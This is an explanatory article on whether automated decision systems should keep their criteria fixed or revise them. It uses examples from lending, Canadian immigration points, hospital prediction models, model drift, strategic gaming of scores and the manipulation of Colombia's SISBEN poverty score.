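# Fixed and Revisable Criteria in Automated Decision Systems

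## What the criteria are and what it means to fix them

An automated decision system is software that turns recorded facts about a person into a decision, or into a prediction that an official uses to decide. Banks use such systems to grant loans, welfare agencies to pick out claims for fraud checks, employers to screen applications, and hospitals to flag patients at risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) covers everything from a simple regression on a few numbers to a large language model, as long as an institution uses the output to decide about people who can only respond, appeal or contest.

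Every automated decision system applies evaluation criteria, meaning everything that determines the outcome of a case: the goal, the features that count, their weights and the cut-off. An organisation can keep its criteria fixed for years or revise them whenever new data arrive. If the criteria stay fixed, a person who is refused can learn the reason and hold the organisation to it. Revision may keep decisions accurate as conditions change, but the reason the organisation gave last year may no longer apply. The choice rarely covers all the criteria at once, because an organisation can change one part without changing the others.

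### The parts of a decision system

A hypothetical lender gives 10 points for each year in the applicant's present job and 5 points for each €1,000 of savings, and approves anyone with 60 points or more. An applicant with two years in her job and €6,000 in savings scores 20 + 30 = 50, so the lender refuses her. The sum is simple, but people had to decide many things before anyone could do it.

A lender that automates its loan decisions has to settle on a goal. It presumably wants borrowers who repay, but it may also want to earn interest, or to serve a town that other banks have left. In ordinary offices such aims often stay unspoken. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, draws on Charles Lindblom's 1959 essay on how administrators "muddle through", mostly finding out what they value by choosing between concrete policies. Software needs the goal in advance,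 and if nobody with authority writes it down, the engineers end up choosing it. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where the move to algorithms favoured the total benefit from the available organs over other ideas of who should get one, apparently with little public debate.

The goal then needs a measurable stand-in, which data scientists call the target variable. "Will repay" has to become something like "no payment more than 90 days late in the first two years". According to *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), practitioners often want to predict an outcome that nobody has observed or measured well. Guerdan, Saxena and Chancellor (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they made do with the data at hand. For instance, they might replace a candidate target that proved too hard to predict. The choice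 of target can do harm. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes an algorithm for finding the sickest patients and offering them extra care. Its designers used health-care costs as the stand-in for sickness, which added to racial disparities in who got the care.

The stand-in also limits what anyone can claim about accuracy, because nobody can observe the ideal target directly. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains in its problem statement that an evaluation can depend heavily on which stand-in the evaluator picks. A report that a revised model is "more accurate" therefore means that it better predicts late payments, costs, or whatever else the designers chose.

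The features are the recorded facts that count, and the weights set how much each one counts. In many systems a learning algorithm estimates the weights from past cases, while in others officials choose them. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, publishes the full points table it uses to rank skilled workers seeking permanent residence through its Express Entry programme. Under IRCC's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria*, a candidate without a partner gets 110 points for being in their twenties, 50 at the age of 40 and none from 45. A doctorate earns 150 points and a bachelor's degree 120. The score is the sum of the points.

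To make decisions from a score, someone has to set a cut-off, which is a separate value judgement. Narayanan gives the example of detaining defendants before trial. In one well-known simulation, the same risk predictions could be used to cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or to cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Nobody can tell from the predictions alone which is preferable. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to settle the question by asking survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents dreaded jail so much that the two researchers concluded that no existing tool can identify anyone risky enough to justify detention.

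The features, weights and cut-off together form the decision rule, the part of the criteria that turns a person's recorded features into an outcome. A version is one dated state of that rule, as the organisation applied it to actual cases. The notice is the last part, and the only one most applicants ever see. In American consumer credit, it must contain more than the result. Under the regulation quoted in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, it is not enough to state only that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

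### Fixing one layer while revising another

Some criteria in Canada's Express Entry system have changed while others have stayed the same. In IRCC's *Canada takes action to reduce fraud in Express Entry system* (2024), the government announced that it would stop giving points for a job offer, because people were illegally buying and selling the labour-market assessments that supported such offers. The change applied to everyone waiting in the pool, but not to candidates already invited to apply. Points for job offers returned under new rules on 3 November 2026. An offer in a well-paid occupation now earns up to 100 points and needs no labour-market assessment, but a candidate can count only the offer or Canadian work experience, not both. IRCC paused its invitation rounds to rescore every existing profile. The points for age, education and language did not change.

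The Canadian cut-off works differently again, because nobody sets it. Shank (2026) explains in *How does IRCC determine cut-off scores for Express Entry draws?* that the government decides how many people to invite and works down the ranking, and the score of the last person invited becomes the cut-off. A candidate can therefore keep the same points and lose her place because higher-scoring candidates joined the pool. Business Standard's *Canada Express Entry* lists cut-offs for science and technology occupations of 486 in July 2023, 481 that December, 491 in April 2024 and 547 on 26 November 2026. Someone with a steady 500 points would have cleared the first three and missed the last. The jump can't be attributed to any one layer, because between the last two rounds the number of invitations fell from 4,500 to 600, the list of eligible occupations shrank from 24 to 11, and the points table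 changed.

In American mortgage lending, the cut-off is staying the same while the score it applies to changes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy much of the country's mortgage debt, relied for decades on a single scoring model, Classic FICO. Their regulator, FHFA, announced the first new models in April 2026 in *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026). The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept the same newer models from 1 January 2027, and Legal 500's *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0* (2026) confirms that its minimum scores will not change. According to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*, a borrower still needs 500 to qualify and 580 for the smallest down payment. But the new models consider how balances change over time, so a borrower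 whose debts have been climbing could score lower than before. A cut-off of 580 may therefore select different people under the new models, which would change the standard even though the number is fixed.

Keeping one layer fixed can force another to change. Suppose the invented lender promises its investors that no more than 5% of borrowers at the cut-off will default, and a cut-off of 60 points has always met that limit. If a recession raises the default rate among borrowers with 60 points to 10%, the lender must either break its promise or raise the cut-off, perhaps to 70. Either choice could be described as "keeping the criteria fixed", so a claim that a system has fixed criteria means little unless it specifies which layer is fixed and over what period.

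### Three explanations of one refusal

The applicant with 50 points can get quite different accounts of her refusal, all of them true.

American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing an applicant. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, they may identify these reasons in more than one way. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Say those people average four years in the job and €4,000 in savings, which earn 40 points and 20. She is 20 points below them on employment and 10 above them on savings, so the notice gives "length of employment" as the reason. The lender may instead compare her with all applicants. If they average a year and a half and €8,000, or 15 points and 40, she is 5 above on employment and 10 below on savings, so the notice gives savings as the reason, although neither the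 rule nor the applicant has changed. The lender need not tell her whether the factor was too high or too low. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) adds that it is unclear whether firms use either method.

A second approach tells the applicant how many points each feature contributed: 30 from savings and 20 from employment, 10 short of the 60 required. If the rule only adds points, this account is exact and she can check it herself. It is less clear when features interact. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model in which extra debt counts against applicants with lower incomes but in favour of those with higher incomes. There is no single correct way to divide that score between debt and income, so whoever writes the explanation has to choose a convention.

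A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Here it might read, "If you had had €8,000 in savings, we would have approved you." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their definition, some variables change while all others stay constant, and the ideal explanation changes as little as possible. Such explanations are attractive because a lender can produce them without describing how the model works internally.

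Changing "as little as possible" requires a way to compare different kinds of change. A third year in the job would also have brought the applicant to 60 points. Whether €2,000 is a smaller change than one year depends on how much money is treated as equal to a year, and lenders usually derive that figure from the spread of their own data. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender might equate a year of work with $5,000 of income and a competitor with $10,000, and so give the same person different advice. The condition that everything else stays constant can also fail. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job to save faster, she may reach €8,000 with no time in the new post, which would leave her with 40 points, fewer than when she started.

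These explanations serve different purposes. Barocas and colleagues treat the main reasons as closer to a justification, because the applicant deserves to know what counted against her, and the counterfactual as practical guidance. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change for next time, "based on the current decision-making model". Explanations used to understand or contest a decision concern one already made, so anyone who kept the version of the rule used to make it can check them. Whether advice about what to change helps the applicant depends on the rule in force when she applies again.

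### What pulls in each direction

A stable rule lets the applicant plan. She can save €2,000, come back and point to her notice, and a court can redo the calculation. The notice is then an enforceable explanation, one that a person, court or regulator can check against the rule used and hold the decision-maker to. Revising the rule helps the lender make fewer bad loans, and it helps later applicants whom an outdated rule would reject for reasons that no longer predict repayment. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, as Barocas and colleagues note, because the economy changes and because borrowers change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the explanations themselves. These two causes call for different remedies. Drift is a change over time in the cases a system meets, or in how their features relate to the outcome it predicts. If a recession makes long service in one job a weaker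 sign of repayment, the lender can see this in recent data and adjust the weight. Gaming means changing one's features to get a better decision without changing the quality that the decision should track, as when an applicant borrows €2,000 from her brother for the week of the application. If the lender only changes the weights, applicants may fake something else, so it may do better to demand a year of bank statements, or to drop the feature, as Canada did with job offers. Cutting the weight on savings to deter such borrowing also hurts the applicant who followed the advice and really saved.

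### Secrecy and automation are separate questions

Whether criteria are fixed is a separate question from whether they are published. Classic FICO served mortgage lenders for decades while its owner kept the formula a trade secret. Express Entry publishes every point but still revises them. IRCC's *Ministerial instructions respecting invitations to apply for permanent residence* states that the system has changed over time and that readers can look up the version in force on the day of any round. A candidate who lost her job-offer points in 2025 could therefore see exactly what had happened, but this did not restore her points.

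The two questions are connected in one way. A secret rule that stays fixed tends to leak, because people can combine the explanations it produces. Suppose the invented lender never publishes its points, but tells our applicant that €8,000 in savings would have been enough, and also that three years in the job would have been enough. Anyone who guesses that the rule adds up points can draw a straight line through those two cases and recover the whole rule. A year in the job is worth €2,000 in savings, and the lender approves whenever years in the job plus savings divided by €2,000 come to at least 6. Barocas and colleagues warn that offering people many varied explanations will eventually risk exposing the model. Revising the weights between notices would prevent this reconstruction, so a secretive lender has a motive to revise them that is unrelated to accuracy.

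Most of this applies whether or not a machine decides. A clerk could apply the loan rule. The CFPB's commentary covers scoring systems, human judgement and mixtures of the two, and in a mixed system the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. Organisations without a predictive model often sort people into priority categories by hand. Liu and colleagues cite research on American housing vouchers in which those categories reflected a loose mix of local ties, health needs and older ideas about the deserving poor.

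People can also be bound too tightly by rules. Narayanan recounts how Viana Ferguson, a Facebook content moderator, came across a photograph of a white family with a Black child, captioned to suggest that the child was a pet. Ferguson could not get it taken down, apparently because no rule covered a meaning that arose only from the picture and caption together. Elsewhere, staff have had so much freedom that the software hardly mattered. In one large trial that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, so revising the tool would have changed little for the jobseekers.

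## How fixed criteria lose accuracy when the world changes

A lender's decision rule can become less accurate over the years even if the lender never changes it, because the lender fitted it to past borrowers and present ones may differ. Statisticians describe this difference using P(X) and P(Y|X), where X is a person's recorded features and Y is the outcome the rule predicts, such as default. P(X) is the mix of cases, including, for instance, the share of applicants who have ten years in their job and no savings. P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given those features, such as the share of people with that record who default. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, calls a change in P(X) alone data drift and a change in P(Y|X) concept drift.

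A change in P(Y|X), such as a recession that makes long service in a job a weaker sign of repayment, makes the rule wrong about people it used to judge correctly. A change in P(X) doesn't affect how accurate the rule is for each kind of applicant, but it changes how many of each kind the rule is applied to. A rule that judges young applicants poorly makes more errors overall once half the applicants are young. P(X) can change even when the people have not. After an update to diagnostic codes, for example, the same illness appears in the data under a different label. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which used American hospital records to predict suicide risk, lists such updates among the causes of model decay.

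New kinds of case are a separate problem, because the old data contain no examples from which to estimate P(Y|X). *DRIFT* (2026) illustrates this with malicious software that contacts its operators through web addresses generated by an algorithm. Criminals keep writing new algorithms, and detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial portion of the types that appeared later. Detectors trained on 2023 data performed well at first but deteriorated within a year or two. Retraining can't help with a new type until somebody has collected and labelled examples of it.

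All of this can happen without anyone knowing the rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that when people know the rule and change their features to suit it, P(X) and P(Y|X) can both shift at once.

### A cut-off that comes to mean something else

A hypothetical lender gives applicants 10 points for each year in their job and 5 for each €1,000 of savings, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. When it introduced the rule, 5% of borrowers with exactly 60 points defaulted. A few years later, the default rate is 9% at 60 points, 7% at 65 and 5% at 70. The lender still wants a rate of no more than 5% at the cut-off, so it raises the cut-off to 70.

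Suppose 600 applicants a year score 60 and another 600 score 65. All 1,200 lose approval, although at the new rates about 96 of them would have defaulted and 1,104 would have repaid. One of them, with three years in his job and €6,000 in savings, would have got a loan in June but is refused in July, even though his circumstances are the same.

Whether the lender chose the right repair depends on why the default rate among borrowers at 60 points rose from 5% to 9%. An applicant can reach 60 points with six years in the job and no savings, or with €12,000 in savings and a job that started last week. Suppose that 3% of the long-serving group and 11% of the savers default, and that three quarters of the borrowers at 60 points are long-serving. The overall default rate is then 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 11% = 5%. If a rival bank attracts people with steady jobs and the proportions reverse, the rate becomes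 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 11% = 9%, although neither group has become riskier.

In that example, only P(X) has changed, and the change has revealed that savings earned too many points from the start. Giving fewer points for savings would correct this, while raising the cut-off would turn away long-serving applicants whose risk is still 3%. If a recession had made both groups riskier, a higher cut-off might be the right response. The default rate at 60 points is 9% in both cases, so the lender has to look at each group's default rate before choosing a remedy.

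### How an organisation finds out

Monitoring the inputs is the quickest check, because an organisation has them on the day people apply. The check compares each feature's recent values with those from the training period, often using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting fraudulent bank deposits, would raise an alert when this test gives a p-value below 0.01 for an important feature, or when a 30-day average of performance falls by more than 5%.

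Input checks produce many false alarms. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined a public set of about 590,000 payment transactions and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted between its two halves, with no consistent loss of performance. The checks can also miss real problems. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) followed a mobile operator's model for predicting which customers would leave. With the threshold frozen, the share of the model's warnings that proved correct fell sharply, and the input monitors did not show why. In principle, input checks cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone, because the applicants look the same and only their later conduct differs.

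An organisation must wait for outcomes to see whether its criteria have lost accuracy. If a lender defines repayment as two years without a payment more than 90 days late, it learns the full result of a loan made in January 2027 in January 2029. By then it has lent for two more years under the same rule. Checking earlier introduces a bias, because a default can show up within months while a clean record takes the whole two years. Hospitals sometimes use a substitute for confirmed results. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, so that staff can check an imaging model against them without waiting. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong.

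Even when outcomes arrive immediately, real changes are hard to distinguish from noise. Only 3.5% of the transactions in Dasari's fraud data were fraudulent, and the error rate fluctuated so much that false alarms from ADWIN, a standard detector of changes in a data stream, used up the entire retraining allowance in 51 of 54 set-ups. In Dasari's simulations of an abrupt change, models retrained on a fixed schedule reached 70% accuracy after the change, compared with about 61% to 62% for models retrained after an alarm. Those simulations assumed immediate outcomes, and alarms based on errors would presumably perform even worse with a two-year wait.

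A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same gap in laboratory testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing. Credit analysts try to fill this gap with "reject inference", which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of accepted ones. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the method's underlying assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. Refused applicants tend to have feature values that are rare or absent among accepted ones, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) notes that models built from decision trees, which are common in credit scoring, cannot extrapolate to such values.

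Retraining doesn't solve this by itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a decision-maker who repeatedly retrains only on data from accepted people can end up arbitrarily far from the rule that full data would have produced, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the rule. Similarly, the lender that moved its cut-off to 70 no longer collects repayment records for people with 60 or 65 points, so if their risk falls back to 5%, its data won't show the change. Because the lender sees when approved borrowers default but not whether refused applicants would have repaid, it can more easily notice that a rule has become too lenient than that it has become too strict. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of people below the cut-off and accept the extra defaults.

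In hospitals, a model's predictions can change the outcomes used to judge its accuracy, because staff act on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of septic shock. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning goes into the record as a false alarm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model may be helping patients even if its predictions seem to get worse after deployment. Retraining the model on those records risks "updating away useful signals", in the words of *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. Leaving some high-risk patients untreated would show whether the model was still accurate, but ethics and regulation often rule that out.

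### How much frozen models have lost

Researchers measure two kinds of accuracy, ranking and calibration, which often change differently over time. Ranking is the ability to put riskier people above safer ones. It is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match actual default rates. For example, about one in ten people given a 10% risk of default should default.

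*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of model on 293,057 loans from 2016 after training them on loans that the American company LendingClub made in 2013. The models ranked loans by risk slightly better than they had on the 2013 loans, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66, but their predicted probabilities of default became less accurate. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predictions missed the observed rates by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A manager who watched only the AUC would not have noticed that the models were underestimating risk.

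Shoeibi and colleagues removed between 64% and 93% of that error by shifting all of a model's predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale. To choose the constant, they had to use the 2016 default rate, which a lender making loans in 2016 would not have known. New models trained on 2016 loans ranked borrowers only slightly better, by 0.008 to 0.016 in AUC.

It is uncertain how much the world had really changed, because the data include only loans whose outcome was settled by some undocumented date. If many of the 2016 loans had not reached the end of their term by then, the data would include those that had already defaulted but not those still being repaid on schedule, which would make 2016 look worse than it was. The data lack the loan terms needed to check this.

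Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, report a larger loss of accuracy on loans from the same lender. They trained one model on loans made before 2010 and then froze it, and they retrained another every year on the previous three years' loans. Over 2010 to 2018, the frozen model averaged an AUC of 0.608, against 0.661 for the retrained model. The gap probably overstates the effect of the model's age. The LendingClub data begin in 2007, so the frozen model learned from a short and perhaps untypical history. The retrained model also learned from the outcomes of loans made only the year before, many of which a real lender would not yet have known.

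The evidence from fraud detection is even more mixed. Ozechi trained an anomaly detector on the earliest 60% of the transaction data Dasari used and tested it on four later periods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alerts that were right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell by 46%. But a detector trained on the third of the later periods also scored lower on the last period (0.22) than on the first (0.30), so most of the fall seems to reflect harder cases rather than an outdated model. A conventional classifier trained on transactions labeled as fraudulent or legitimate showed no significant loss. The anomaly detector looks for unusual transactions without using those labels, which may make it more vulnerable to changes in ordinary spending.

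The longest follow-up comes from medicine. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (*Emerging algorithmic bias*, 2025) trained models on operations carried out in US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tracked the models' performance on nearly 1.57 million further operations up to 2023. Accuracy and calibration worsened for all three outcomes, most of all for readmission, whose actual rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Drift can also be sudden, as with a sepsis model cited by Davis and colleagues, whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic and which had to be temporarily withdrawn.

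### Frozen rules that held up, and updates that did harm

Some frozen models have lost little accuracy over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong intensive-care data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. In predicting death, the 2008 model had an AUC of 0.852 and the 2017 model 0.878, while the 2013 model scored highest, at 0.881. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* found that a model built on patients in Catalonia from 2010 to 2015 did almost as well on patients from 2016 to 2019, with its ranking score falling only from 0.747 to 0.741. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification and their Robustness Over Time* (2025) compared a frozen risk-assessment model with one retrained for each new batch of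 cases. Both averaged an F1 of 0.87, though the frozen model's score fell slightly in the last two batches.

The two medical results concern ranking, which also stayed accurate in Shoeibi and colleagues' lending data. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care in Silesia, helps explain why. Between 2010 and 2020, the links between many individual features and death changed significantly, but the changes partly cancelled out and the model still ranked patients well. It overpredicted death in later patients, but re-estimating the baseline risk can correct that kind of error.

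The choice of cut-off affects how long a system's weights can stay fixed. An organisation that takes the top 600 people on a list uses only the ranking, as Canada does when it invites immigrants by score, and can probably leave its weights unchanged for longer than a lender that promises a 5% default rate. The lender relies on predicted probabilities, which can become inaccurate even if the ranking stays accurate.

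Updates can also make a model worse. Davis and colleagues ran a second set of models that they recalibrated whenever a monitor detected a decline. For readmission, six recalibrations restored accuracy and calibration, but the model caught a smaller share of actual readmissions than it had in 2013. For pneumonia, four recalibrations kept the probabilities stable without restoring accuracy. Accuracy had fallen faster for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates improved it for both without closing the gap. In the same model, the updates improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the cases, than for women. An update aimed at the average patient can therefore serve a smaller group less well.

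Frequent updating also has drawbacks. Rahman and Tabassum found that recalibrating every year lowered the average calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026 but made performance vary more from year to year than not recalibrating, although with only nine years of data the difference could be due to chance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews work on hospital records in which repeated updates could raise the number of false alarms while the AUC looked stable. In that work, retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone.

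A few well-timed updates to a model may work better than no updates or frequent retraining. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes an earlier study by Davis and others of kidney injury after a heart procedure. In that study, retraining the model once and recalibrating it twice over six years gave better calibration than leaving it unchanged or retraining it every year.

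### When the evaluators change their minds

In some systems, Y is a fact that doesn't depend on who records it, such as a missed payment. When Y is instead a person's judgement, such as whether a job application is strong or an answer is helpful, the standard for that judgement can change even if the cases stay the same.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for a pattern among developers who were using language models to grade the output of other language models. The developers needed criteria in order to grade, but they worked out what they wanted by grading, and kept revising the criteria as they went. Some criteria did not exist before the grading began because they made sense only in relation to particular outputs. Shankar and colleagues compared this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as common errors turn up, and suggested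 that evaluators re-grade earlier outputs after a change.

In hiring, a change in a recruiter's criteria could easily be mistaken for a change in the applicants or the job. Suppose a recruiter has scored 150 applications when she notices that the best candidates explain why they left their last job, and she starts giving credit for it. A model trained on all her scores would mix two standards. An analyst would see the link between features and scores change partway through, as if P(Y|X) had drifted, although neither the applicants nor the job had changed. Retraining the model on her recent scores would make it apply the new standard without anyone having decided that it was better.

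Later studies give reason to doubt that revising criteria always improves them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people who had already set criteria from their own knowledge added new ones about formatting and readability after seeing the model's output. Language models also changed their criteria after seeing outputs. The study raises the question of whether such changes reflect genuine discovery or overfitting, where evaluators tailor their criteria to the few examples in front of them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. In the first two, they grew more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they sometimes gave good marks to answers with mediocre references. An organisation could test for overfitting by applying the old and new criteria to fresh cases and asking people who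 had seen neither set which decisions they would defend.

Tool-builders have since taken criteria drift as a starting point. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a system that helps people derive scoring criteria from cases. It argues that the criteria must also combine into rules that cover every case, including unusual ones, and distinguish high scores from low ones. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the automated grader fixed and audits the criteria it receives, so that a change in the marks can't come from a change of grader. It also found that some grading errors came from the evidence given to the grader, rather than from the grader or the criteria.

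## How people adapt to criteria they know

Drift can make a rule less accurate even if nobody outside the organisation has seen it. People who know the rule also have a reason to change the features it counts. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to choose its pupils. But *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that books are cheap, and that parents who learned of the rule could fill an attic with unread ones before applying. The number of books would then reveal little about the child.

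### When it pays to change one's features

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game with two moves. The decision-maker, called the Jury, first publishes a rule that accepts some sets of features and rejects others. Each person, called the Contestant, then compares the value of being accepted with the cost of changing features. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A rejected person switches to the lowest-cost acceptable set of features if that cost is below 2, and otherwise does nothing. The Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their original features, so it has to account for these reactions when choosing a rule.

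The hypothetical lender approves anyone with 60 points, and each €1,000 of savings earns 5. Suppose a loan is worth €120 to an applicant, and she can borrow money to show in her account for the week at a cost of €40 per €1,000. Each missing point then costs her €8, so borrowing pays for anyone fewer than 15 points short. An applicant with 50 points spends €80 to borrow €2,000 and gets her loan. One with 40 points would have to spend €160, more than the loan is worth to him, so he doesn't borrow. The lender therefore unknowingly approves everyone who would score above 45 without borrowing. Its records show hardly anyone between 45 and 60 points and many applicants at exactly 60.

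If the lender knows these costs, it can raise the cut-off to 75. Someone with a true score of 61 will pay €112 for the 14 points she lacks, while someone with 59 would need 16 points, costing €128, and gives up. The lender again approves almost exactly the people it wanted. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can get as close as one likes to the best possible rule when costs are "separable". Costs are separable when the cost of a change is the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones, or zero if that difference is negative, as with borrowed savings and unread books.

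With other kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues show that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no efficient algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule unless the complexity classes P and PLS are the same. These are worst-case results, and approximate answers can still help. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and a rough estimate of the spammers' costs, though they modeled the spammers' reactions rather than observing them.

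### Gaming, improvement and what the lender sees

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, applicants who change their features never change what they deserve, so every change is gaming. Real applicants can also improve, which means that their true outcome changes along with their features.

Suppose 100 borrowers honestly score 60 points and 5 of them will default. Another 100 score 50 points and 12 of them will default. If the second group games the score by borrowing €2,000 for the week of the application, all 200 people score 60 points and 17 default, a rate of 8.5%. If the second group instead saves €2,000 over a year, and the savings and the habit of saving lower its default rate to 5%, all 200 again score 60 points but only 10 default. The mix of scores, P(X), changes in the same way in both cases, but only gaming changes P(Y|X), the default rate among people with a given score.

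The cluster of applicants at 60 points therefore shows the lender that people are responding to its rule, but the lender can't tell whether they are gaming the rule or improving until the loans have run their term. Many will be doing some of both. If real saving lowers the newcomers' default rate only to 8%, the whole group's default rate is 6.5%, and the rule is somewhat less accurate even though nobody cheated.

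Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, give the example of a borrower who starts paying her debts on time after learning that this raises her credit score. Her motive is strategic, but she probably becomes a better credit risk. They also describe people who get around a rule that would have classified them wrongly. A job applicant might change the name on her application to get past a model trained on biased hiring decisions. This is gaming by the definition used here, because her ability has not changed, but it makes the decision more accurate.

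### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s, Colombia began to concentrate its social spending on the poor and needed a way to identify them. Under SISBEN, a system first used in 1994, interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods asking about housing, utilities, education and family. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied about 18 million urban records collected between 1994 and 2003.

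At first, local politicians had little need for the formula because many people believed an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose before mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Some time after July of that year, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the scores show a sharp break at exactly 47, with far more people at or just below the cut-off than just above it. The break grew until 2003. General household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to look poor, show no such break.

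Camacho and Conover also looked for places where an unusually large share of the families interviewed in one month gave almost identical answers. They identified about 415,000 people, of whom 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in a 1993 national survey. About 91% had been interviewed after 1997. Some of the similarity could be innocent, since poor families may own similar things. But that can't explain why one municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Their records also named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

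When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the original scores. Whoever manipulated the system had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. But four municipalities in one province had entered whole-number scores, averaging 20, that the formula could not have produced.

Some families cheated too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their possessions, or borrowing and lending children. But the patterns in the data mostly suggest manipulation by officials, who may have had an electoral motive. Mayors could not run for consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or a chosen successor. The break at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer. It seems to have been smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers, which suggests that scrutiny limited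 the manipulation.

In the game described by Hardt and colleagues, each person spends resources to change their own features, but in Colombia an official could change a family's record in the hope of winning its vote. Knowing the formula made this much easier, because the official could find one set of answers that gave a low score and enter it repeatedly. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a later version of Camacho and Conover's study, which estimated the manipulation at 7% of the national health and social security budget.

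Colombia has replaced the scoring method several times since. *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez 2020), a report for the Colombian digital-rights group Fundación Karisma, describes the fourth version, which the government began to design in 2016. The national planning department worried that the share of people with low scores was rising while surveys showed poverty falling. Gaming could have caused this, but so could a difference in coverage, since the surveys were representative of the country and SISBEN only covers the people it interviews. The new formula includes each person's predicted capacity to earn income. The department also planned to compare people's answers with at least 34 public and private databases, including tax, pension and loan records. An early comparison with pension and health records flagged 653,000 cases in which people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead.

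Karisma asked the department which variables it used to predict income and what studies supported them. The department refused, saying that disclosure might lead people to alter their records fraudulently and so endanger "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country".

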